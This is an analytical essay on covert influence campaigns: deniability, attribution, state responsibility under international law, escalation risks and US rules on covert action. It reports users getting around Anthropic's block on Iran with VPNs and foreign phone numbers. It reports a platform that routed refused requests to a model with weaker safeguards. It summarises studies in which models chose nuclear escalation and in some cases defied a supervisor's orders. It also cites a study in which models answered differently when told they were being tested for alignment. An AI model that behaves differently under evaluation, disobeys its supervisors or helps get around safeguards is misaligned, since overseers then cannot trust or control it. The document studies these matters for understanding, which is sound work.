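Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many covert operations were never plausibly deniable and that sponsors often benefited from this. They treat whether outsiders can tell who is responsible and whether the sponsor admits it as separate questions. In 1964, a British committee similarly called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's involvement, and "deniable" if there was reasonable evidence of it but ministers could still deny it in Parliament.

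A covert operation that is widely recognised but never admitted can warn an adversary without publicly forcing it to respond. In the mid-1960s Britain worked covertly against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and President Nasser knew who was in charge and sent them a Christmas card. An open secret can also please voters. John F. Kennedy's approval rating reached 82 per cent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The KGB considered a forgery useful even after it was exposed, because it might remind a foreign leader of things the Americans really had done.

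However, most of these examples involve raids, arms shipments and secret wars, which can work whether or not anyone knows who is behind them. A fake graphic designer in San Diego influences readers only while they believe she exists. Open secrecy therefore suits campaigns that aim to frighten or impress much better than campaigns that aim to persuade. The Social Design Agency may have gained from being caught, but people would presumably have stopped talking to "Viktor" if they had known what it was.

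On another reading, Kennedy's rating shows only that he survived a failure, since he did not plan to be exposed and voters often rally to a leader in a crisis. Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that operations that stayed secret are missing from the record. They also concede that ambiguity makes covert action less precise and spreads rumours that nobody controls. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, De Buchet (2025) adds that better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia, although the Kremlin still exploits unacknowledged operations that others can identify. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) argues that whether exposure hurts a government depends largely on how it fits the story of danger already accepted by the audiences that keep the government in power.

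### More control leaves more evidence

A sponsor may like to be suspected, but it seldom wants anyone to have proof. Controlling an operation produces proof, including written orders, payments that leave a trail, as Farfield's did, and reports to the official checking the work, which would reveal the campaign to anyone who stole them.

Covert sponsors prefer vague instructions and long silences because each order, payment or report could reach an outsider who can identify them. If the chance of that were 1 per cent per contact, to take an invented figure, a ministry that dealt with its contractor once a week for four years would make 208 contacts and have an 88 per cent chance of being identified. With only 20 contacts, the chance would be 18 per cent.

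An autonomous agent seems to help a sponsor stay hidden, in influence operations as in hacking, because after the initial setup it can work for months with few messages. Each time a person steps in to set up servers or restart a campaign after a shutdown, investigators get another chance to link the campaign to somebody. A sponsor may therefore give an agent more freedom than it otherwise would. It can also train a model to favour its views, so that the agent needs fewer orders. O'Brien suspected something similar at *Encounter* magazine, that the CIA had carefully picked an editor who would publish what the agency wanted without being pressured.

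But the number of messages is a poor measure of how much they reveal. A press officer already knows the ministry's policy, but somebody has to write it into an agent's files. If the sponsor with 20 contacts uses a hosted model, and the model's maker has an even chance of discovering those files, the probability of exposure rises from 18 to 59 per cent. That is still lower than the contractor's 88 per cent, but the leak would contain the whole plan, whereas a contractor's leak might contain a single invoice.

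| What control requires | Human contractor | Agent on a hosted model | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Messages and meetings, which staff remember | Standing instructions that the maker can read | Standing instructions on the sponsor's machines |
| Payment | Invoices and bank transfers | A customer account with payment and contact details | Bills for hardware or rented servers |
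| Checking the work | Status reports | Conversations and logs, partly in the maker's hands | Logs, if the sponsor keeps them |
| Reaching the public | Accounts and posts that platforms can see | The same | The same |

### Two campaigns whose files led back to a state

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two campaigns that tried to hide a government's involvement but left its name in their own material. People still directed much of the work in both, so the cases are better evidence of how records can expose a sponsor than of how fully autonomous agents behave.

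The operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, which Anthropic labels GTG-84002, avoided visible links to the United Arab Emirates. Its operator created a front organisation by copying the identity of a real Swiss one, and left the UAE out of the testimony ghost-written for the UN. An internal report described the apparent "independence" of the operation's social media network as its "greatest strategic asset". But the file of standing instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

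The file is a strong lead but would be weak proof on its own. A recipient's name shows whom the author was writing for, but not that the recipient had ordered anything. A consultant hoping for a contract might write the same sentence. Anthropic also found that the operator had funded the social media network, but its public account does not set out all the evidence for attributing the operation to UAE officials.

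The case labelled GTG-34001 involved three accounts belonging to people at Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room in a Mashhad seminary; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users hid their location with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were.

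Users probably told the model which ministry the work was for because it improved the results. Without that information, the model would produce a generic plan. The culture ministry's user wanted documents with official branding and a nine-part plan for influence abroad. In that user's words, the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". But the published content was presented as the work of foreign writers and independent news outlets, and during the 2026 war it attributed false claims to American research institutions such as Brookings and RAND.

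This attribution is firmer than the one to the UAE, at least on the public evidence, because the users' statements matched the branding on their documents and public sources confirmed the positions of some of the people involved. An impostor could have typed an institution's name, but would also have had to match the branding and the confirmed positions.

Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations. It traces four to a state institution or to officials, and in each case people inside the state or close to it used Claude themselves. It traces two only as far as commercial firms, LKM and the Istanbul company BBS. The other three were domestic or exile campaigns with no known state sponsor. These cases suggest that a government can still hide its role better by hiring a firm than by using software, though nine cases that one company chose to publish cannot establish a rule.

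### When no company holds the logs

If a sponsor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI provider can observe the operation, and providers were the most useful source of evidence in these cases. However, a hacker or a disgruntled employee can still copy the agent's standing instructions, much as hackers took the Social Design Agency's files.

Platforms also still see how the accounts behave, which can show that a group of accounts belongs together and often where its operators are, but rarely identifies an office or the official who approved the campaign. Meta, for example, traced the network of fake Americans to Iran, but the finding that the state backed it came from investigators cited in The New York Times. With open-weight models, exposure without full attribution will probably become more common, with campaigns losing their accounts while their sponsors can still deny involvement.

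Work can also end up divided among several hosted models. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a platform for virus research that, when Claude refused requests, sent them to a rival model with weaker safeguards. If an influence campaign worked this way, each company would see only part of it, though companies can compare what they have. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan network that posted in batches of 50 tweets. Basu calls the AI companies "unlikely intelligence agencies", and a government they accuse can counter that its accuser is a private American business.

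A sponsor that runs its agent on private machines still faces a trade-off between control and deniability. If it deletes the agent's logs because they could leak, it may be unable to tell whether the agent or somebody else caused an incident. A government in that position would be tempted to say that it had not ordered whatever happened.

### "The agent did it" as a legal excuse

No government is known to have blamed an influence operation on an AI agent that acted by itself, though the excuse is an obvious one. IntelEye made a different excuse, accepting that it had run the agents but claiming that the work was defensive research. The usefulness of blaming the agent depends largely on who operated it.

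Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, although it is not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four of the articles bear most directly on attribution.

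| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | In a campaign run by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, including ministries, intelligence services and their officials | An intelligence officer deploys the agent |
| 5 | Other bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity | A company with official powers deploys it, which is unlikely in covert work |
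| 7 | Organs and Article 5 bodies acting in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | The officer breaks the service's own rules on using agents |
| 8 | People or groups who in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A public relations firm runs agents for a ministry |

If an intelligence service runs the agent itself, blaming the agent is a very weak excuse. The software has no legal personality, so the relevant conduct is the officer's use of it. Article 4 attributes that use to the state, just as it would if the officer had used a printing press. Under Article 7, this holds even if the officer exceeded their authority.

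A private contractor gives the state a better defence. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets. But it declined to attribute their abuses to the United States, because that would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for mines laid in Nicaraguan waters, because the people who laid them were paid by the United States and acted on the instructions and under the supervision of American personnel.

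The judgment also dealt with a document much like the files that guide AI agents, a 1983 CIA manual for the contras on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare. The court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but it did not treat any resulting violations as American acts. Similarly, a ministry that gives a firm a general doctrine file might be responsible for the file but not for everything the firm's agents do with it. The case is different if the ministry uses the file to order a specific unlawful act, because Article 8 also covers people who act on a state's instructions.

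The law therefore gives sponsors another reason to supervise loosely. The more closely a ministry directs its contractor's agents, the stronger the case that their acts are the ministry's own. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test, "overall control", which would make it easier to hold a state responsible for an organised group's acts. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, though some lawyers still prefer it.

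Lawyers disagree about how an AI agent fits into this scheme. Some treat it as a tool and consider only the people behind it. Others object that Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and that an agent may do something that no person chose or foresaw. They would base responsibility on the earlier decision to release an unreliable system, or extend the idea of control to software. Lawyers also disagree about obligations that require intent or knowledge. If the contractor wanted angry comments and the agent forged an evacuation order, it is unclear whether anyone had the necessary intent.

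The tool view is more convincing when officials run the agent, since a state should not be able to avoid responsibility by using a machine it cannot predict. It is less decisive when a contractor runs the agent, because, according to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The commentary suggests asking whether the act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. That is hard to judge when an agent has a broad goal, though it was also hard to judge for the contras.

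A government could also be plainly responsible for a fake account without having broken international law. In the same judgment, the court described coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, and lawyers disagree about whether lying to voters counts as coercion. Blaming the agent may therefore be more useful in diplomacy than in court. It gives an embarrassed ally a reason not to press the matter, which is roughly what the British committee of 1964 meant by "deniable".

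### Blaming the wrong state

All of this assumes that investigators have found the right country. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Their malware contained traces that pointed to North Korea, and some analysts initially saw links to China as well. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then showed that someone had forged one of the most persuasive traces. In October 2020, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

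AI makes several familiar clues less useful. OpenAI could connect the International Burke Institute to Russian speakers partly because of the untranslated word *svetofor*, which a better translation would have removed. Anthropic says that in hacking, sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation, because individuals can now do what once required a state. The origin of a model doesn't identify its user either. According to American officials, both Iran and private groups in Israel built their agents on Chinese models, so an investigator who recognised the model and blamed Beijing would have been wrong in both cases.

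Investigators can calculate how much weaker a clue becomes when it is easy to forge. Suppose they think there is a 25 per cent chance that a certain country ran a campaign, and then find phrases typical of that country's earlier operations. Such phrases appear in 60 per cent of the country's campaigns and 2 per cent of other campaigns. The clue is therefore 30 times as likely if the country ran the campaign, which raises the probability that it did to 91 per cent. Now suppose that imitation becomes easy and the phrases appear in 20 per cent of other campaigns. The same clue then raises the probability only to 50 per cent, but investigators who did not know that imitation had become common would still report 91 per cent.

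More clues help identify a sponsor only if they are independent. Ten phrases matching one old campaign are little better evidence than one, because an impostor could have copied them all. The same impostor would struggle to forge both a payment record and a public staff list. Hosted models can make attribution more reliable because the maker holds registration details and months of conversation as well as the finished posts. When a campaign uses an open-weight model, investigators depend more on the accounts' style and behaviour, which other groups can imitate.

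Delay makes the problem worse. More than two years passed between the attack on the Olympics and the American charges, but a government facing an election may feel it has to respond within days, perhaps by retaliating against a country that did nothing. That country would struggle to prove its innocence, because a guilty government would also deny running the accounts. Cormac and Aldrich recall a rumour from the insurgency in Iraq that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to punish the Iraqis. American governments had denied real operations for decades, so a truthful denial would have persuaded few people in Baghdad.

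## How a covert campaign can escalate a conflict between states

A covert campaign can worsen a conflict between states even when nobody blames the wrong country for it. Escalation here means that a government takes more hostile action than before, such as expelling diplomats, closing a border or firing missiles.

A covert campaign can escalate a conflict between states in four ways. Leaders may act on an event that the campaign invented. The target may discover the campaign and retaliate. The campaign may keep stirring up hostility after its sponsor wants calm. Or opposing automated campaigns may provoke each other without officials on either side deciding to escalate.

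### Leaders who act on a fabricated event

On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The quote was false, and the site attributed it to Moshe Yaalon, who had left the post seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and wrote on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the report was entirely false, and the exchange went no further.

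In 2018 Reuters identified AWD News as part of a network of websites that spread Iranian propaganda. Nobody has shown that officials in Tehran knew about this article or wanted Pakistan to issue a nuclear warning. The incident is the clearest known case of a senior official mistaking a planted story for a real threat and responding with a threat. There is no public evidence that Pakistan changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

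A planted story preceded a much larger crisis in the Gulf the following year. Early on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency carried remarks attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, that called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised the Palestinian movement Hamas. Qatar said that hackers had planted the remarks and that it had sent alerts within 45 minutes. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting them anyway, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of a July 2017 Washington Post article. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt immediately banned Qatari media, and in early June they broke off relations with Qatar. Its neighbours also closed their borders to it, and the blockade lasted until January 2021.

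Suspicion over who planted the quotes shifted from Russia to the UAE within weeks. Snopes (2017) quotes a CNN report of 6 June that American investigators believed Russian hackers were responsible. In July, American intelligence officials told The Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or hired someone to do it. DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reports that the Emirati minister Anwar Gargash called the story untrue. The officials' account is more specific than the earlier suspicion of Russia, but they spoke anonymously and released none of the intelligence, so outsiders cannot check it.

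Sources also disagree about whether the false quotes caused the break. Good Authority's *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* calls the hack the first recorded cyberattack to provoke a protracted international crisis, and Arab Center Washington DC describes it as essentially the spark. Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, calls it a "convenient pretext". Jones, who works at a university in Qatar, studied automated Twitter accounts that attacked the country. In one sample from 20 May, four days before the hack, about 1,500 of these accounts used a hashtag that called Qatar the bankroller of terrorism. Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, cites earlier work by Jones that traces the preparations to mid-April, and concludes that the intention to escalate already existed.

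The evidence that the quotes served as a pretext is stronger. The same governments had quarrelled with Qatar over the same complaints in 2013, and a government that had believed the quotes could have reconsidered after Qatar denied them. If the UAE planted the quotes, its leaders knew they were fake, and the operation did what they wanted. Saudi leaders may still have believed the quotes, and even a pretext can affect when a crisis starts, because it gives a government a justification to offer its citizens. But the Qatar case is better evidence that a fabrication can help leaders who already want a confrontation than that it can trick reluctant leaders into starting one.

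Ünver argues that authoritarian governments are easier to push into escalation because they lack a free press and civic groups to check a story quickly. This is plausible for the Gulf, where state-controlled outlets had strong reasons to ignore the denial. It fits Pakistan less well, because Asif belonged to an elected government in a country with many independent journalists. He responded to the story before any of them could check it.

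### Retaliation for the campaign itself

Governments have retaliated for influence operations, but so far in limited ways. In December 2016 the Obama administration responded to Russian interference in that year's presidential election by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing two Russian compounds and imposing sanctions on two intelligence services. The interference also included the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails, so it is hard to say how strongly the administration would have responded to the fake accounts alone. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, American military hackers cut off internet access at Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, according to later press reports.

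In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson gives a reason to expect such restraint. He argues that states often hide their part in a conflict to keep it from growing, and that their adversaries sometimes help keep the secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. The US government knew but said nothing, because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. By staying silent, each government also signaled to the other that it wanted to keep the war limited. On this view, an unacknowledged campaign is safer than an open one because the target is free to ignore it.

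Research on hacking supports Carson. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states over 11 years, and most of it was minor. In survey experiments reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019), Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that did similar damage. An influence operation usually damages nothing physical, so it should give a government even less reason to use force.

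By the end of 2022 Meta had removed more than 200 covert influence networks, and none is known to have led to a military attack in reply. If these were 200 independent trials, one could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such attacks was below about 1.5 per cent. The real upper limit is higher, because many of the networks targeted people in their own country and some sponsors ran several of them. Even a rate of 1 per cent would be alarming if sponsors ran thousands of campaigns.

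Carson's mechanism may work less well for influence operations than it did over Korea. Few people saw the air battles, and the two governments largely controlled what the public learned about them. A social media campaign is visible from the start, and a technology company or a university may reveal its sponsor even if the target government does not want the matter discussed. Restraint also depends on the target knowing that it faces a covert operation. Asif thought he was answering an Israeli minister, so any inclination to overlook foreign propaganda did not affect his response.

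### Campaigns that continue after a ceasefire

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Its operators created almost all of the accounts in 2023, but about 99.5 per cent of the posts appeared after the start of 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June that year, starting a 12-day war. The campaign ran during the war and continued after the fighting stopped.

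On 23 June, Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners, between 11.17 a.m. and 12.18 p.m. At 12.05 p.m., during the strikes, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news organisations republished it as real, and BBC Persian later flagged it as fabricated. From 12.36 p.m. the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison to free the inmates. Most of these posts had almost no audience, though one reached 46,000 views, and no crowd freed the prisoners. Sending civilians to a building that aircraft had just bombed could have killed some of them.

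Fittarelli and colleagues think the most likely operator of PRISONBREAK is an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, mainly because of the timing. Someone without advance knowledge of the strike would have had to make the video in less than an hour. They could not prove this, and they consider American involvement a less likely but serious possibility. Dawn reports that a parallel investigation by Israeli newspapers found Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used fake accounts and AI to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. Autonomous agents do not appear to have run PRISONBREAK, because its accounts posted during regional working hours and mostly through the desktop version of X, as a team of office workers would.

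A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. That day the network questioned it and urged followers to keep working to overthrow the government. The network then turned to Iran's water and electricity shortages, and it was still posting when the study came out in October. If the sponsor wanted the ceasefire to lead to calm, the campaign continued after its sponsor's policy had changed. But a government can stop bombing an enemy and still hope that the enemy's government falls, so the posts may have been exactly what the sponsor ordered. An Iranian official reading them on 24 June could not have known whether Israel was acting in bad faith or a contractor had not yet received new instructions.

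Milder cases are better documented. Radio Moscow was still airing the story that the United States had created AIDS months after Soviet scientists had disowned it. In 1956, Radio Free Europe encouraged Hungarian fighters even though the United States did not intend to help them. In these cases, operators continued a hostile campaign or went beyond it, against their sponsor's interests. No public case shows such a campaign breaking a ceasefire or restarting a war.

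### Influence operations in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reviews Iran's use of AI from January to June. It concludes that AI made Iranian propaganda faster to produce and better suited to foreign audiences, but did not change the strategy behind it. Much of the evidence comes from other firms' studies. Recorded Future also sells intelligence on such threats, so it gains when customers take them seriously.

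The Storm-2035 network had been posting about Scottish independence and the British monarchy. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, it began openly supporting the Iranian government, and it shared an AI-generated picture of a destroyed American base. An account called Attack Alarm posed as an Israeli missile-warning service during the 2025 war, but in 2026 it stopped posing as one and promoted Iranian claims. A false missile warning could cause panic within minutes, though Recorded Future does not report that the account's posts caused any.

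Some of the false content showed major events that had not happened. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video showed the ship on fire. President Trump publicly accused Iran of using AI to spread disinformation. Another company, Cyabra, counted more than 40 million views for 47 inauthentic accounts that posted fake videos of American military funerals and distressed soldiers. Hundreds of these videos probably came from two or three prompts.

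These audiences are far larger than those of most campaigns described earlier. People look for news during a war, so content about the war may need less help to spread. One person can also account for several views, and Recorded Future cautions that the state's role in making the most popular videos is uncertain. The maker of one series, which portrayed Trump and Netanyahu as Lego figures, told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Iranian embassies and diplomats drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, but they posted under their own names, so this was not covert.

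There is no public evidence that any of these fabrications led a government to order a strike. American commanders knew whether their carrier was on fire, and the war had begun before most of the false videos appeared. But a government has much less reliable information about a remote border clash or a crowd in a hostile capital. It can also mistake real evidence for a fabrication. Some people dismissed genuine photographs of large pro-government gatherings in Tehran as AI-generated, and an official who did the same might underestimate an opponent's support or ignore a real warning.

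### Opposing campaigns that provoke each other

Operators of rival states' covert campaigns have already argued with each other online. In December 2020 Facebook removed French and Russian networks active in Africa, especially in the Central African Republic. It linked the French accounts to people associated with the French military and some of the Russian ones to Prigozhin's organisation. Accounts on both sides posed as local people, commented on each other's posts and accused the other side of being fake. People, rather than AI agents, appear to have run the accounts, and the rivalry between France and Russia in the country had much larger causes.

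The rival hashtags used during the Qatar crisis were probably not a similar contest, because their growth suggests that bots on one side met a mostly human response on the other. Ünver counted 54,508 uses of a hashtag calling for governments to cut relations with Qatar between 2 and 7 June 2017, and 11,356 uses of one saying that the people of the Gulf rejected a boycott. The first spread very quickly, as an automated campaign would, while the second grew gradually.

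SIPRI gives a hypothetical example of two AI systems driving each other towards more aggressive behaviour. One state's agent learns that more aggressive hacking gets through defences, and the other's learns that striking back protects its network better than passive defence. Each improvement gives the other side a reason to go further. Agents in an influence campaign could escalate in a similar way if they learned that the angriest reply drew the most attention.

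How fast this could happen depends on how many replies each post provokes. Suppose each post by one side's agents draws an average of 0.9 posts from the other side's, and vice versa. An exchange that starts with one post then dies out after an average of ten in total. If the average number of replies is 1.1, each round is 10 per cent larger than the one before, and the volume per round grows tenfold after about 24 rounds. People who answered three times a day would take eight days to reach that volume, while agents that answered every ten minutes would take four hours.

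Platforms limit how often an account can post, and many of the replies would reach only other agents. Such an exchange would affect relations between states only if officials or voters mistook it for public feeling, or if one government treated posts by the other's agents as statements of policy. No public report describes two autonomous campaigns escalating in this way, so this is the most speculative of the four dangers.

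### Language models in crisis simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely cited experiment on how language models behave when they make decisions for a state. Eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by how escalatory it was, giving a nuclear attack 60 points and a peaceful gesture minus 2.

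Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations with each of five models, all now obsolete, in each of three scenarios. No model significantly reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. They called the work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

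The concern also applies to newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment on 12 later models. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both players moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was unintended.

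In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displays. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels, as a share of its 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Level of tactical nuclear use or above | Level of strategic nuclear threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
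| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

There were so few games that Gemini's 7 per cent represents one case and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice more severe. Payne's scale also ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so the first column may include games in which a model only threatened a strategic attack.

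In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, so its restraint in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. When they calmed a crisis, they did so by using less violence.

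*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five attempts at the same question produced the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

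Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's models had repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games of that length, which is still far below the rates in the table. Payne's models also faced an opponent that fought back, and each game ended with a winner, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision that had no consequences.

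The wording of a test can change the results as much as the choice of model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that told them they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. The language a model reasons in may have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as Jensen and colleagues summarise it, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English. A simulation may therefore understate or overstate how readily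 a model would escalate a conflict elsewhere.

### From a simulated president to an agent that posts comments

These experiments provide little evidence about AI agents in influence operations, because the models in them controlled simulated armies and could escalate a conflict directly, for example by launching a missile. An agent that posts comments can make a conflict worse only if its posts change what officials, soldiers or voters do, and none of the experiments measured that.

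The agents' goals also differ. Payne's models played leaders who stood to lose territory or power, and Rivera and colleagues gave their nations aims that sometimes conflicted. An agent in an influence campaign is more likely to have a goal such as attracting replies or damaging a politician's reputation. It may become more inflammatory because anger gets attention, even if the same model would be cautious when playing a president in a war game. It could also start a crisis by inventing a quotation, as AWD News did, without any inclination to war. A model's behavior in a war game therefore doesn't establish whether it would start a crisis while running an influence campaign.

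The instability of the answers probably does carry over, so a sponsor should not expect every copy of a model to handle a sensitive news event with the same care. In a more relevant experiment, agents would run opposing campaigns on a simulated platform, and researchers would show the posts to experienced officials. The researchers could then compare these officials' recommendations with those of similar officials who had seen only accurate news.

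### Which danger delegation increases most

The danger that delegation to AI agents probably increases most is that a campaign continues after its sponsor wants to de-escalate, because the agents' standing instructions stay in force through a ceasefire unless somebody changes them. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each post 50 replies a day. If an order to stop took six hours to reach them, they would post another 12,500 hostile replies before it arrived. If it reached only 95 per cent of them, the rest would still post 2,500 a day. Even an immediate stop would not remove the copies that other people had already made.

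The difference between AI agents and human operators is smaller than it appears from these numbers. A sponsor that runs every agent on its own machines could stop them in minutes, while an order to stop might take days to reach scattered exiles. The danger is greater when a contractor runs the agents, or when several offices have copied the same instructions and nobody has a full list. Most posts made after the sponsor tried to stop the campaign would also have few readers. But they would appear when the other government was looking for signs of bad faith, and it could not tell whether they came from a forgotten agent or were ordered deliberately.

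AI agents working at scale should produce more campaigns for target governments to discover, but those governments' past responses give little reason to expect military retaliation. The agents' speed would matter most if opposing agents quarrelled, though there is no evidence yet that such a quarrel would affect relations between states.

A fabricated event could do the most harm. Delegating a campaign to an agent makes fabrication somewhat more likely, because the agent could invent a threat that its sponsor never ordered and might not know to disown. People can also fabricate events without AI, and a leader would still have to believe the story and act before anyone corrected it. The story that Asif believed attributed the threat to a minister who had already left office, a mistake that a current model with a search engine would be unlikely to make.

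## Approvals, legal limits and the means to stop a campaign

A government can try to control a delegated campaign by approving it in advance, checking what the operators publish and keeping some way to stop them. The United States has made far more of its rules public than the other sponsors discussed here, and press investigations show how those rules worked in one large campaign.

### Presidential findings and the military exception

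American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government hides its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first issue a finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, but in urgent cases the president has up to 48 hours to write it down. It cannot approve an action that has already happened. In December 1985, Ronald Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's part in an arms shipment to Iran. Congress wrote the present rules in 1991, after the scandal that followed.

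In the finding, the president must list the agencies taking part and state whether the action will use outsiders who are not subject to American government rules. The intelligence committees of Congress normally receive the finding before the action begins, though in extraordinary circumstances the president can restrict it to a few congressional leaders. Since 2014 the president has also had to keep a written plan for responding to the exposure of each type of activity. An AI agent could make the rule about outsiders harder to follow. Kolt asks whether an agent may delegate parts of its task to other agents or to people. An agent that hired a freelance writer abroad without asking could bring in an outsider whom the president had not disclosed.

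The same law bans covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because the ban depends on intent, it does not cover the fallout that the Church Committee described, in which stories meant for foreigners reached Americans.

In December 2019 Congress exempted military propaganda from the covert-action law. Section 1631 of that year's defence act (a note to *Principal Information Operations Advisor* in the U.S. Code) counts secret military operations in the "information environment" as traditional military activity, which the covert-action law doesn't cover. The act calls these operations "clandestine", which normally means they are supposed to go unnoticed. In *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, Chesney (2019) points out that the act's definition also includes operations that people will notice but whose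 sponsorship the government intends to deny. Chesney thought Congress was probably wrong to require only quarterly briefings, since it already required notice of sensitive military hacking within 48 hours. Congress added a similar rule for information operations in December 2022.

| Rule | Covert action | Military information support operations |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a written finding | The commander of a combatant command, such as Central Command |
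| When Congress hears | Normally before the action starts | Within 48 hours after a new plan starts or an old one changes in scope |
| Who hears | Intelligence committees | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| Later reports | Significant changes and failures | Quarterly briefings and an annual list of plans, audiences and costs |
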